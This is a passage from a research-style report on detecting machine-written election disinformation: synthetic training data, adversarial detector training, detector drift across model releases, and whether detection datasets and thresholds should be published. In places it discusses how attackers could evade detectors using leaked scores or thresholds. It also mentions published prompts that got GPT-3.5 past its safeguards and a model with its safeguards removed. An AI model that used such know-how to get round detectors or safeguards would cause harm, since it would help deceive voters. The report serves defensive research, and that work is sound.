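Training detectors on PropaNews beat the best earlier method by 3.6 to 7.7 points, depending on the detector and the test. The paper's summary reports these as F1 gains, but they match the AUC scores. The propaganda techniques helped most on PolitiFact. On Snopes they made almost no difference to RoBERTa, and results varied by several points between training runs.

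Detectors trained on Grover's articles were close to guessing when people had written the falsehoods. Training on PropaNews improves detection, but the Snopes scores are still barely above 50%, too low for a platform to rely on such a detector to remove posts.

RoBERTa improved with more synthetic data until the researchers had generated about five times as many articles, then levelled off below its score after training on human-written fake news. Huang and McKeown attribute about 48% of the remaining errors to recent events missing from the model's training data, and about 30% to facts available in public reference works. Accuracy on false articles was 69% for those published before 2019 and 52% for later ones. Election rumours tend to concern events of the past few days, which are often harder to judge for a detector without access to current news.

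### Training a detector against a generator in rounds

Grover and PropaNews each supply a fixed set of false articles, but an operator can revise an article after a detector catches it. Researchers imitate this in adversarial training by letting the generator adapt and then retraining the detector on the new articles.

*RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example. In each of five rounds, the generator, a small language model, rewrites 500 real news articles with altered facts. The detector searches about 811,000 news articles for the three passages most similar to the text it is checking and uses them as evidence. It then trains on the new false articles and an equal number of real ones. The system also turns the detector's results into a written critique, which the generator uses in the next round.

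Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with three different generators and compared RADAR with two simpler ways of training the same detector. They also tested all the detectors on false articles by GPT-5.3 Instant, which had played no part in training. The ranges show AUC for the three generators, with evidence search switched on:

| Training method | Main test | Articles by GPT-5.3 Instant |
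|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of false articles | 64.1–71.3% | 58.8–65.9% |
| Five rounds, generator doesn't adapt | 68.3–71.4% | 63.2–66.5% |
| Five rounds, generator adapts (RADAR) | 74.2–75.6% | 69.2–69.6% |

Letting the generator adapt raised RADAR's scores by about 3 to 7 points on the main test, and some of the benefit carried over to an unfamiliar model. The evidence search contributed more, since scores were 7 to 15 points lower without it. Both this result and the errors that Huang and McKeown found suggest that detectors lack facts more than examples of style.

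The search didn't help at all when it found only passages that shared little wording with the article. It probably wouldn't help with a rumour about Eastmere's polling place that no newspaper has covered. Ma and colleagues used only one benchmark and did not measure how much the results vary between runs.

Adversarial training has so far concentrated on a few kinds of attack. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed defences against misinformation written by language models in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*. They found adversarial training against generated news and against falsehoods written in a disguised style, but no defence aimed directly at messages tailored to particular readers.

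### When synthetic examples mislead

If machines wrote every false article in a training set and people wrote every true one, a detector can score well by learning to tell machine writing from human writing. It may then misclassify cases like the Eastmere clerk's true reminder. The risk applies to RADAR, whose false articles all come from language models. It may also apply to PropaNews, because Schuster and colleagues showed that a detector can identify one machine-written sentence in a human-written article.

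*Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) found that detectors trained only on human-written articles also did well on machine-written fake news, but detectors trained on machine-written articles did not do well on fake news written by people. Since detectors tend to be biased against machine-written text, the paper recommends using a smaller share of it in training than the detector will encounter in use. Including true machine-written articles should also help, because authorship then no longer reveals whether an article is fake.

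Adding synthetic examples to training data doesn't always help, even when the task doesn't involve authorship. *Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection* (2025) found that they had only a limited effect on detecting whether a post supported or rejected a false claim.

Synthetic examples also go out of date when developers release new models. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured this with 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite the abstracts, and set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector trained on one version's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of that version's rewrites.

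They then tested each version with a detector trained only on the same company's earlier versions, as a defender would have to do on the day of a new release. For 18 of 20 versions, the detector still caught at least 85% of the rewrites. But it caught only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. These two models had the largest changes in vocabulary from their predecessors. Across all pairs of versions, the more their vocabularies differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (a correlation of −0.85).

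Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) report in *Hitting a Moving Target* that when OpenAI released GPT-5.4, a leading commercial detector flagged only 34% of the new model's abstracts, although the detector was almost perfect on older models. They explain that many different rules can perfectly separate the human and machine texts in a training set. Only some of those rules also work on the next model's writing, and nothing in the training data shows which ones.

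Detectors can still work on text from new models. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers mostly also worked on five models absent from their training data, as long as the type of text stayed the same. When it changed, one detector's performance fell to near chance. *LLMTrace* (2025) found newer models slightly easier to detect than older ones, probably because its training data contained more text like theirs. Detection therefore depends on how closely the training text resembles the text being checked, and a model's release date is only a rough guide to that. The exact detection rates for scientific abstracts and question answers may not carry over to election posts.

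Defenders could add examples from every new model, but Nakajima and Mizuno found drawbacks in two ways of doing this. Running 23 detectors side by side, one for each version, caught almost all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts, because each detector added its own mistakes. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some.

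## How can data made for detectors help someone generate disinformation, and what should be published?

The texts and labels that researchers publish to train detectors usually give an attacker little help, because a language model can write similar texts for a few dollars. The scores and settings of a detector that a platform uses would help more, since an attacker can't easily get them elsewhere. Researchers have no common rule for what to publish, and some have released the kind of material that others withheld.

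### What ElectAI contains

ElectAI is a collection of 9,900 English-language tweets about US elections, many of them alleging fraud. *Classifying Human-Generated and AI-Generated Election Claims in Social Media* (Dmonte, Zampieri and colleagues, 2024) labels each tweet as human-written or with the name of the model that wrote it. The models were small versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, with about seven billion parameters each. The training set has 2,000 tweets from each model and 2,000 from people, and the test set has another 1,900.

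The human-written tweets come from an existing dataset of posts about the 2020 presidential election. To sort the claims, Dmonte and colleagues drew up a taxonomy with three parts:

- **Jurisdiction:** whether a county, a state or the federal government is involved.
- **Infrastructure:** equipment, such as voting machines and ballots, and processes, such as voter registration and vote counting.
- **Claim of fraud:** corruption, illegal voting or something else.

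The claim that clerks in Eastmere counted one box of ballots twice would fall under ballots, vote counting and "other" fraud. The taxonomy first had 36 categories, which the team reduced to 12 after students had used it to label 600 tweets. The students often disagreed about the labels. Their agreement, measured as an F1 score, was 0.86 on whether a tweet mentioned a state, but only 0.16 on voter registration and 0.59 overall.

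Dmonte and colleagues then filled a template with categories from the taxonomy and state names, and had the models write tweets to match. This gave them synthetic examples on a wide range of election topics.

### Why the students scored worse than a coin toss

The best classifier, a version of RoBERTa, distinguished the four sources with an average F1 score of 0.983. In a second round of labelling, the students also guessed whether a person or a machine had written each of 950 tweets, and they were right only 36.5% of the time.

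Of the 950 tweets, 700 were machine-written, so someone who called every tweet human would have been right 26.3% of the time, and someone who called every tweet machine-written would have been right 73.7% of the time. The students' score was below the 50% expected from a coin toss, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they read the clues backwards.

An accuracy of 36.5% means about 347 correct answers. That figure alone doesn't show how many tweets the students called human, which could be anything from 353 to 853. Dmonte and colleagues also report that "about 19% of the annotators" could identify the machine-written tweets. This makes most sense as the share of machine-written tweets that the students recognised, or 133 of 700. The other 214 correct answers must then have been about human-written tweets:

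| | Called human | Called machine-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 214 | 36 | 250 |
| Machine-written | 567 | 133 | 700 |
| Total | 781 | 169 | 950 |

On this reading, the students labeled 82% of the tweets as human-written. If half of the tweets had been machine-written and the students had judged them the same way, they would have been right about 52% of the time, which is close to guessing.

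RoBERTa also had an advantage in the comparison. It was trained on 8,000 labelled tweets, and the machine-written ones came from the same models and template as those in the test. Dmonte and colleagues note that each model's writing patterns are easy to spot when its tweets appear in a row, but hard when they are mixed with others.

### Which parts of the release help whom

The Language Technology Lab, the research group that hosts ElectAI, lists two sets of files and the code for training the classifiers. Together with the paper, they offer something to both sides:

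| Part | Use for a defender | Possible use for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written tweets | Learning what real claims look like | Texts to imitate |
| Machine-written tweets with the model's name | Training an authorship detector | Texts to imitate or copy |
| Taxonomy labels | Sorting claims by subject | A list of subjects to cover |
| Template, printed in the paper | Making new training data when new models come out | Producing posts in bulk |
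| Classifier code | Building and checking a detector | Building a similar detector to practise on |

Every part of a dataset made for detectors can help both defenders and attackers. Whether to publish a part therefore depends on how much it would add to what an attacker already has, rather than on a label of "safe" or "dangerous".

### What an attacker gains

The uplift from a release d can be written as

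U(d) = V(A + d) − V(A)

where A is everything the attacker already has, such as language models, public posts and money, and V measures how well an operation works with those resources. V could be the share of readers who take its posts for human writing, or the number of posts that get past a detector. The same release therefore gives less uplift as better models become available to everyone. If the attacker can recreate the released material, the uplift is also worth no more than the money and time this would take.

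**Texts to imitate** are cheap to recreate if a machine wrote them. Vykopal and colleagues estimated in 2023 that generating all 1,200 of their false news articles through ChatGPT would cost about $10, or less than a cent each. ElectAI has about 7,000 machine-written tweets. At the prices in Musser's 2023 cost model, generating that many posts would cost $4 to $17. Copying the published tweets would be risky, because defenders can download the same file and search for matches.

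Human-written examples are harder to replace because they show how real people make a claim. The ones in ElectAI had already appeared on Twitter, so republishing them gives an attacker little new material. Posts that a platform has just removed and nobody else has kept could help an attacker more.

Examples can make a model's output more like real disinformation. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative*, measured this indirectly while building a search tool for analysts. The analyst enters a narrative, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is harmless plant food. A language model writes ten imaginary texts expressing it, and the tool looks for real texts that resemble them. The search works better if the imaginary texts are close to what people write.

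The team scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right texts appear near the top of the list. These are the scores for two of the models on the main dataset:

| What the model received | Gemma 3, safeguards removed | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The narrative only | 0.295 | 0.321 |
| Also real texts, chosen without expert labels | 0.457 | 0.421 |
| Also summaries of related texts, made without expert labels | 0.494 | 0.426 |
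| Also real texts, chosen with expert labels | 0.464 | 0.488 |

Examples raised both models' scores considerably. Expert labels helped GPT-4o, but Gemma did better with summaries that a program had made from unlabelled texts. Someone could therefore get much of the gain from any large collection of posts on the subject, even one that wasn't prepared for training detectors.

These scores measure resemblance, and a text can resemble real disinformation without persuading anyone. On two smaller datasets, the full method did only slightly better than an ordinary search, or worse. The experiment shows that examples can matter, but it doesn't show how much ElectAI would help someone trying to deceive voters.

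A plan of topics helps someone generate disinformation most when it includes details. Vykopal and colleagues had models write articles from either the title of a false story or the title and a one-paragraph summary. With the summary, the articles supported the story more and contradicted it less. They also contained fewer new arguments in its favour, probably because the models repeated those in the summary. Some models had no information about the war in Ukraine until the summaries supplied it.

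ElectAI's taxonomy has no such details. Its categories, such as "illegal voting" and "vote counting", would be familiar to anyone who followed the disputes after the 2020 election. Even the more useful summaries are easy to recreate, since Vykopal and colleagues wrote theirs from published fact-checks.

**Ratings of what convinces readers** cost much more to reproduce, because people have to supply them. Along with the DisElect test set, Williams and colleagues published the results of experiments testing whether 2,340 participants could recognise machine-written text. An attacker could use such results to choose a model or a type of text.

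The data would still give an attacker only limited help. An attacker would probably have guessed the main result, that newer models sound more human, and the ranking of models from before mid-2024 is now of little use. The ratings also measure how human a post sounds, which is different from whether readers believe it. Operators can collect their own feedback from likes and shares, although these don't show whether a post changed anyone's mind either. A dataset showing which false claims had kept people from voting would be far more sensitive.

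**Detector scores and thresholds** (the scores above which a detector flags a text) can help an attacker the most. *FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) cites research in which language models used detectors' results to write fake news that the detectors missed. If a platform keeps its detector private, an attacker can't buy this information cheaply.

Fooling a detector helps an attacker only if someone uses that detector or a platform's detector makes similar mistakes. Thresholds in particular don't transfer well between detectors. The best thresholds Vykopal and colleagues found for 13 detectors on the same set of articles ranged from 0.04 to 0.99. ElectAI's classifier code is therefore a minor risk unless a platform adopts a detector trained in the same way.

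### How to measure uplift

These comparisons are based mostly on costs and reasoning. Huang and McKeown measured how much their synthetic articles helped a defender, but not how much they would help an attacker.

Such a test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two groups of volunteers the same language model, budget and time to write posts about an imaginary election, and give one group ElectAI as well. Readers would then judge each post without knowing which group wrote it. The researchers would also run the posts through a detector that neither group had seen, and they wouldn't need to publish any of them.

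By the sample-size formula used earlier for turnout, detecting a rise in humanness from 50% to 55% would take about 1,570 independent judgements per group. In practice it would take more, because judgements of the same post or by the same reader are not independent. A team that recruited as many readers as Williams and colleagues did could probably still collect enough. The result would also depend on the participants' experience, because a dataset that doesn't help a professional could save a beginner a week of work.

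### What six projects published

Two other projects faced this decision. For *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite real news into true and false versions, and kept 27,667 of these texts as a dataset called F3. Spitale and Germani built FakeSpotter, a detector that uses a language model to score a text on 19 features, such as emotional language and faulty logic, and combines the scores into an estimate of risk.

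| Project | What the public can get | What the public release leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grover (2019) | Code and all three sizes of the model | The news articles used for training, which required an application |
| PropaNews (2022) | Synthetic articles and code for the detectors | The generator |
| F3 (2023) | Code, prompts and synthetic texts | The original human-written falsehoods |
| DisElect (2024) | The test requests and the results of the reader experiments | No part of the test set |
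| ElectAI (2024) | Labelled tweets and classifier code | The students' guesses about who wrote each tweet |
| FakeSpotter (2026) | A description of the method, with some of its weights and a threshold | Prompts, detailed scoring rules and the finished model files |

In June 2019 the Grover team released the code and the smaller models to everyone, but gave the largest model only to research teams that applied. More than 30 teams received it. By September other large language models had become public, and the Grover team saw little harm in releasing its largest model too.

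Rowan Zellers's *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019) gives several reasons for the release. Grover's articles were not yet good enough to do serious damage, and an operator would still need a lot of human labour to keep them on message. A serious adversary could also afford to build a larger model, since Grover had cost only about $35,000 (the paper by Zellers and colleagues lists $25,000 for training and $10,000 for data collection). Finally, researchers needed a strong generator to study defences properly.

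The first of these reasons is out of date, since current models write convincing articles with little supervision. But the release also matters less now, because an attacker would have no reason to choose Grover over a recent open-weight model.

Huang and McKeown, by contrast, released the PropaNews articles and detector code but kept the generator private, because they worried that someone could use it for political falsehoods, dangerous medical or financial advice, or false evidence in legal proceedings. They also warned that it might produce toxic text, because they had trained part of it on propaganda.

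Withholding the code gave limited protection, because the paper explains how the generator works and which public models it uses, so a skilled team could rebuild it. It mainly stopped people who lacked the skill or patience to do that, and within a year of the paper they could get false articles by asking a chatbot. It also hindered defenders. Huang and McKeown list producing harder training data as an appropriate use of the generator, but other researchers would have to build their own to do that.

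Lucas and colleagues did nearly the reverse, publishing the prompts that had got GPT-3.5 to write false news despite its safeguards. They wanted others to be able to reproduce the work, and asked people to use the prompts responsibly. To limit misuse, they left out the human-written falsehoods they had collected. Judged by uplift, they withheld the wrong material, because the falsehoods came from existing datasets and fact-checking sites, where an attacker could already find many of them. A working way around a popular model's safeguards was harder to find in 2023, although the prompts have probably lost most of their value as developers replaced the model.

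DisElect consists of requests for disinformation rather than finished disinformation, and the requests use no tricks to get past safeguards. An attacker could easily write similar ones. Publishing them may do more harm to defenders, because a developer could train a model to refuse these particular requests without making it refuse others like them. The model's score would then overstate how reliably it refuses such requests. Researchers can guard against this by keeping some test requests private.

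Spitale and Germani restrict the most material. They withhold FakeSpotter's prompts, detailed scoring rules, model files, thresholds and weights, because an attacker could use them to adjust a text until the detector rated it as low risk. Researchers can request access if they state a purpose and agree not to pass the material on or use it to avoid detection. The team decides each request separately.

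The paper doesn't fully follow this policy. Its discussion of limitations describes the scoring rules as available in a public repository, but its release statement lists detailed scoring rules as restricted. It also prints several of the weights and the main threshold. An attacker who read it closely would learn a lot about what the detector looks for, but other researchers would still lack some of what they need to repeat the tests exactly.

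### Arguments for openness

Open data lets other people find mistakes. For example, the ElectAI test set should have 850 human-written tweets, going by Dmonte and colleagues' description of how they built it, but their table lists 875. Anyone can download the file and count them. But the students' guesses are not in the listed files, so outsiders can't check whether the students called about 781 tweets human.

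Researchers also depend on one another's data. Dmonte and colleagues took their human-written tweets from an earlier project, and Upravitelev and colleagues tested their search tool on three existing datasets. Even FakeSpotter relies on public data, since about 240 of the 768 texts that Spitale and Germani collected came from FakeNewsNet, a collection of fact-checked articles. If every project had withheld its data, later researchers would have had to build their own datasets.

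Zellers and colleagues made the same argument about generators, writing that there would be "little recourse" against attacks if researchers kept them private. Their results partly supported this, since articles from a smaller Grover model had helped a detector recognise those from the largest one.

A released dataset can stop helping defenders within a few years. Lucas and colleagues trained detectors on news from before September 2021 and on versions of it written by GPT-3.5. The detectors' average F1 score was 0.93 on other texts from that period but 0.80 on later ones. On human-written articles alone, both true and false, it fell from 0.70 to 0.51. Old examples also lose value for attackers, who need stories that fit current events.

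Vykopal and colleagues published their articles and code, mostly on the grounds that attackers face few obstacles anyway. They reject security through obscurity, the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. They argue that withholding the articles would not be an effective protection because anyone can easily find out what a language model will write, and that the public has a right to know about the risks.

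The operations that OpenAI and Anthropic exposed fit this argument, since the operators got their text by prompting a commercial model. But those cases can't show whether anyone has trained an open-weight model on a research dataset, because neither company would see that training.

The argument applies well to synthetic articles that cost $10 to recreate, but not to the threshold of a detector in daily use, which an attacker can't recreate by paying for more text.

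### Arguments for restriction

The main argument for restriction is that attackers who know what a detector looks for can avoid it, and defenders then have to find new signs. Spitale and Germani regard openness as a means to good research, so they are willing to limit it when the harm could outweigh the benefit.

Keeping a detector's settings private is more reasonable than keeping a cipher's design private. Engineers who reject security through obscurity often point to encryption, where a good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, because only the key is secret and the user can easily change it. Detectors have no equivalent of a key. A platform can change its detector's threshold, but lowering it flags more innocent posts and raising it lets more disinformation through.

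Secrecy only buys time, however, because attackers can still learn from which of their posts a platform removes.

Spitale and Germani also offer a reason to worry less about their detector. FakeSpotter looks for features that they believe make falsehoods persuasive and likely to spread, so an attacker who removed those features to escape detection might end up with a text few people share. This holds only if the features do make falsehoods spread, and Spitale and Germani haven't tested the detector on texts designed to fool it. The tradeoff would also offer little protection against false claims about when to vote, because a sentence like "Polls close at noon on Tuesday" can keep someone from voting without emotional language or faulty logic.

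A team can publish withheld material later, as the Grover team did, but it cannot take back a release, because copies will remain in circulation. This is a further argument for caution when the uplift is uncertain and possibly large. It has less force for material that an attacker could recreate in an afternoon.

### Options between open and closed

Vetted access, which both the Grover team and Spitale and Germani chose, lets researchers study sensitive material without giving it to everyone. It becomes less secure as more people receive the material. Suppose each of 30 teams has a 2% chance of leaking a model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is

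1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

Vetting is therefore better at delaying wide access than at preventing it. A delay is useful if defenders use the time to prepare.

Zellers disliked vetting for other reasons. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and the team had made up the rules by itself. Another group with a more powerful generator could choose quite different ones. Later teams did choose differently, as the PropaNews team withheld its generator and the F3 team published its prompts.

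A team could also let people use a model through a website without releasing the model. Zellers doubted in The Gradient that this would work, because a website that allowed too much would not prevent misuse, and one that allowed too little would hold back research on defences. A public website for a detector would need to limit how many texts each person can submit, so that attackers can't keep revising a draft until the detector misses it.

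Zellers wanted researchers to agree on rules that would encourage reproducible work but discourage publishing an attack before there was a defence against it. One suggestion was to publish the code of a smaller model along with the paper, and let reviewers vote on whether to release the full model. Upravitelev and colleagues used only models that were already public, and left for future work the question of whether anyone should release models trained specifically to write disinformation, and with what controls.

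Until such rules exist, a team can decide separately whether to publish each part of its work. Publishing synthetic texts, broad taxonomies and the training data of experimental detectors is easy to justify, because they help other researchers and give attackers little. Publishing a new way around a current model's safeguards is harder to justify before the developer has had time to fix the flaw. The settings of a detector that a platform relies on should stay private, except to outside researchers who check how many innocent posts it flags.

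Any vetting process also has to decide who counts as a defender. Universities can easily show a research purpose, but a volunteer group that tracks rumours in Eastmere may have no institution behind it and no time to apply. Yet false claims about one town's polling places are the ones that large platforms and national fact-checkers are most likely to miss.

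## Can machine-written election text be recognised from its wording?

The best detectors recognise several hundred words of ordinary chatbot prose almost every time and very rarely flag human writing. They are less reliable on a single short post, and much election talk reaches readers in that form. Machine-written posts also seem to be a small share of political discussion, so even a detector with a low error rate can flag more human-written posts than machine-written ones.

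### How the detectors work

One method is to train a classifier on texts that researchers have labelled as written by a person or by a language model. A model already trained on a large amount of text, often RoBERTa, turns each text into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into a score from 0 to 1. When the score is far from the label, the training program adjusts the model slightly to bring the score closer. After several passes through the examples, the researchers choose the score above which a text counts as machine-written, and test the classifier on texts not used in training.

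A classifier will use any difference between the human and machine text, even one that has little to do with authorship. Chatbots tend to give longer answers than people, for example, so a classifier could do well just by measuring length. *Detecting the Machine* prevented this by matching each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count.

The other main method needs no training examples, because it uses a language model's own word probabilities. Chatbots tend to choose words that language models consider likely. A detector can therefore run a text through a model, note the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, and average the logarithms:

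score = (1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the model gave three words in one post probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The post's score, the average natural logarithm of those probabilities, is −1.07. Another post, with a less expected word in the middle, has probabilities of 0.3, 0.01 and 0.2 and scores −2.47. The first post looks more like machine text because its score is higher. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses a version of this test with probabilities from Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model.

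An unusual subject makes text less predictable to a language model, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Binoculars, a widely used test, corrects for this with two related models. It divides how unexpected the text is to one model by how unexpected the other model's predictions are to that same model. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes little. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Tests of this kind can still misclassify official notices and form letters, because people also write these in very predictable words.

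These tests work best with the probabilities from the model that wrote the text, which defenders rarely have. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) points out that the tests still need a few examples to set the threshold.

Simply asking a chatbot who wrote a text used to work badly. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 models released since July 2024 who wrote each of the same 860 documents. GPT-4o was right 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, was right 94% of the time.

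### A classifier for election tweets

In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California built a classifier to look for machine-written tweets about the 2024 US presidential election. They followed the approach of the ElectAI classifier, whose examples came only from small open-weight models, but made new examples with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 8B.

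The human-written examples were tweets about the 2020 election, posted before ChatGPT existed, so very few can have come from a language model. For each one, the team had a model write a new tweet on the same topic in the style of a Twitter user, which kept the classifier from relying on the topic.

The training set had 12,000 human-written and 12,000 machine-written tweets. GPT-4o and Llama 3 wrote 4,000 each, and Claude and Gemini wrote the other 4,000 between them. The test set had another 6,000 tweets, half human-written and half machine-written. The team trained RoBERTa in three passes over the training set, and the model reached an F1 score of 0.96 on the validation data.

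An F1 score doesn't give the false-positive rate, but if the classifier made both kinds of mistake equally often, it missed 4% of the machine-written tweets and wrongly flagged 4% of the human ones.

The validation tweets also resembled the training tweets more closely than real ones would. The same four models wrote both sets, following the same instruction, about the events of 2020. In 2024 people were discussing other events, and anyone running an operation could have used a different model and different instructions.

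### Why scores on familiar models are too high

Dawkins and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect tweets by one language model and tested it on tweets by others, using 11 divisive topics such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. After training on GPT-4o mini, it was 99.8% accurate on that model's tweets, 80% on Llama 3 8B's and 71% on those of a smaller Llama model. Such a drop isn't inevitable, since training on Llama 3 8B gave 98% accuracy on GPT-4o. But a defender who doesn't know which model an operator uses can't tell which case applies.

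The likely cause is that a classifier learns patterns peculiar to its training set. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) examined which features of a text led to each classification, and found that many detectors rely on stylistic cues specific to one dataset. The classifiers that scored highest on familiar data also overfitted to its quirks.

Ready-made detectors varied even more. On GPT-4o's political tweets, the commercial detector GPTZero was right 94.5% of the time, Binoculars 57%, and OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 only 38%, which is worse than guessing. When Dawkins and colleagues used models adapted to write more like ordinary Twitter users, all the ready-made detectors did little better than guessing. Human readers were right 61% of the time about tweets from the standard GPT-4o and 54% of the time about those from the adapted version.

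### Results for current detectors

In tests on longer texts, the best detectors now catch nearly all fully machine-written text and rarely flag human writing. Desai and colleagues tested the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models on about 36,000 documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but Epoch AI got similar results with detector versions from June 2026. In its test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages and missed at most 2 of 297 that recent models had written from a simple request. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 4% of the human passages.

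All three tools did worse when the models were told to imitate a particular author, missing between 10% and 18% of the passages. Epoch AI counted only a clear verdict of "AI" as a detection.

Free detectors can be much worse. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

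Most posts are far shorter than the documents in the study by Desai and colleagues, which averaged 751 words, or Epoch AI's passages, which averaged about 500. The University of Chicago study included short texts, and The Decoder reports that Pangram's error rates on them mostly stayed below 1%, while GPTZero and Originality.ai struggled with the shortest.

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on Reddit and Telegram messages in 17 languages and on machine-written imitations of them. The best classifier had an AUC (guessing would give 0.5) of 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those of more than 150.

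The researchers then tested the classifiers on tweets from real automated accounts, which an earlier study had identified because they sometimes posted text revealing that they were automated. The best AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.72. Tests without training scored between 0.54 and 0.59. Even 0.72 may overstate how well the classifiers would work on other accounts, since these were carelessly run and dated from 2023.

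**Other languages.** Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, compared detectors on posts from MultiSocial, a collection of 472,097 social media texts in 22 languages. They also built a simple detector of their own, a linear probe. It reads the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a text, and learns a straight dividing line between human and machine text. These are the AUC scores:

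| Detector | English | German | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, no training | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the same language | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RoBERTa, trained on another language | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Linear probe, trained on the same language | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Linear probe, trained on another language | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

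Every detector did best in English. The probe's performance dropped the least in other languages, and it came close to its best with 100 training examples or fewer. That could help defenders in a country whose language has few labelled posts. The best classifier from Trokhymovych and colleagues also did worst in Chinese, scoring 0.73, compared with above 0.93 in each of the other 16 languages.

Many people have a chatbot improve or continue text they have written. In tests by Quaremba and colleagues, Binoculars did no better than guessing on paragraphs that a person began and a model extended. RoBERTa scored 0.75 and the probe 0.94, although the probe fell to 0.81 when its training examples came from other writing tasks.

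Recognising machine-written text is difficult partly because it is unclear how much editing by a model should count. In the study by Desai and colleagues, when people supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose, the leading models detected the machine's contribution in 77% to 81% of cases. But their benchmark counted any editing by a model as machine prose, and in one set of lightly edited texts the model had typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram reports AI assistance only above a certain amount of editing. Neither definition is wrong, but a platform would have to choose one before labelling posts.

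Some tools also return a verdict of "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays written before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" as machine-written and accepting less confident verdicts raised the false-positive rate about tenfold.

A detector can fail on text from a newly released model, as happened with GPT-5 and scientific abstracts, but the best commercial detectors have often still worked. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero identified all 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Among older open detectors, performance changes much more for some than for others when a model is updated. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports tests on successive versions of four commercial models, in which RoBERTa's AUC shifted by as much as 0.55 between versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, while that of Binoculars never shifted by more than about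 0.08.

Outside a laboratory, nobody knows for certain which texts are machine-written. Desai and colleagues ran general-purpose models on 1,000 news articles newer than every model tested, and the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that the detector Pangram labelled human-written. These could be false alarms, or texts by newer models that Pangram missed. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero and Pangram gave different labels to 118 of 1,000 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled machine-written.

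### A limit on any detector

Better engineering can't remove every error, because a person and a machine may write the same sentence. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector obeys

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, or AUC for short, is the area under a curve that plots, for every possible threshold, the share of machine texts a detector catches against the share of human texts it wrongly flags.

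TV, the total variation distance between human and machine text, is the largest difference, across all properties a text can have, between how often machine texts and human texts have that property. It is 0 if people and machines are equally likely to write each text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

The limit follows from this definition. "The detector flags it" is itself a property of a text, so the share of machine texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts by TV at most. If TV is 0.3, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human posts can catch no more than 31% of machine posts. Adding up these ceilings over all false-positive rates gives the area under the best possible curve:

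0.5 + 0.3 − 0.3²/2 = 0.755

Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improve, and their estimates did fall from smaller to larger versions of GPT-2. But the prediction has not held up well for the ordinary prose of today's chatbots. A detector that catches 97% of machine texts while flagging almost no human ones implies a TV of about 0.97 for the texts in that test. Developers train chatbots to be helpful rather than to write like a random member of the public, which gives them a recognisable style. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the developer behind 98% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. The limit matters more for very short posts and for models adapted to imitate ordinary users.

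### Judging many posts together

The limit applies to all the text a detector examines at once, which can be more than a single post. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that anyone checking whether a program runs an account can usually collect many of its posts, and a clue that is weak in one post becomes strong evidence if it recurs across many.

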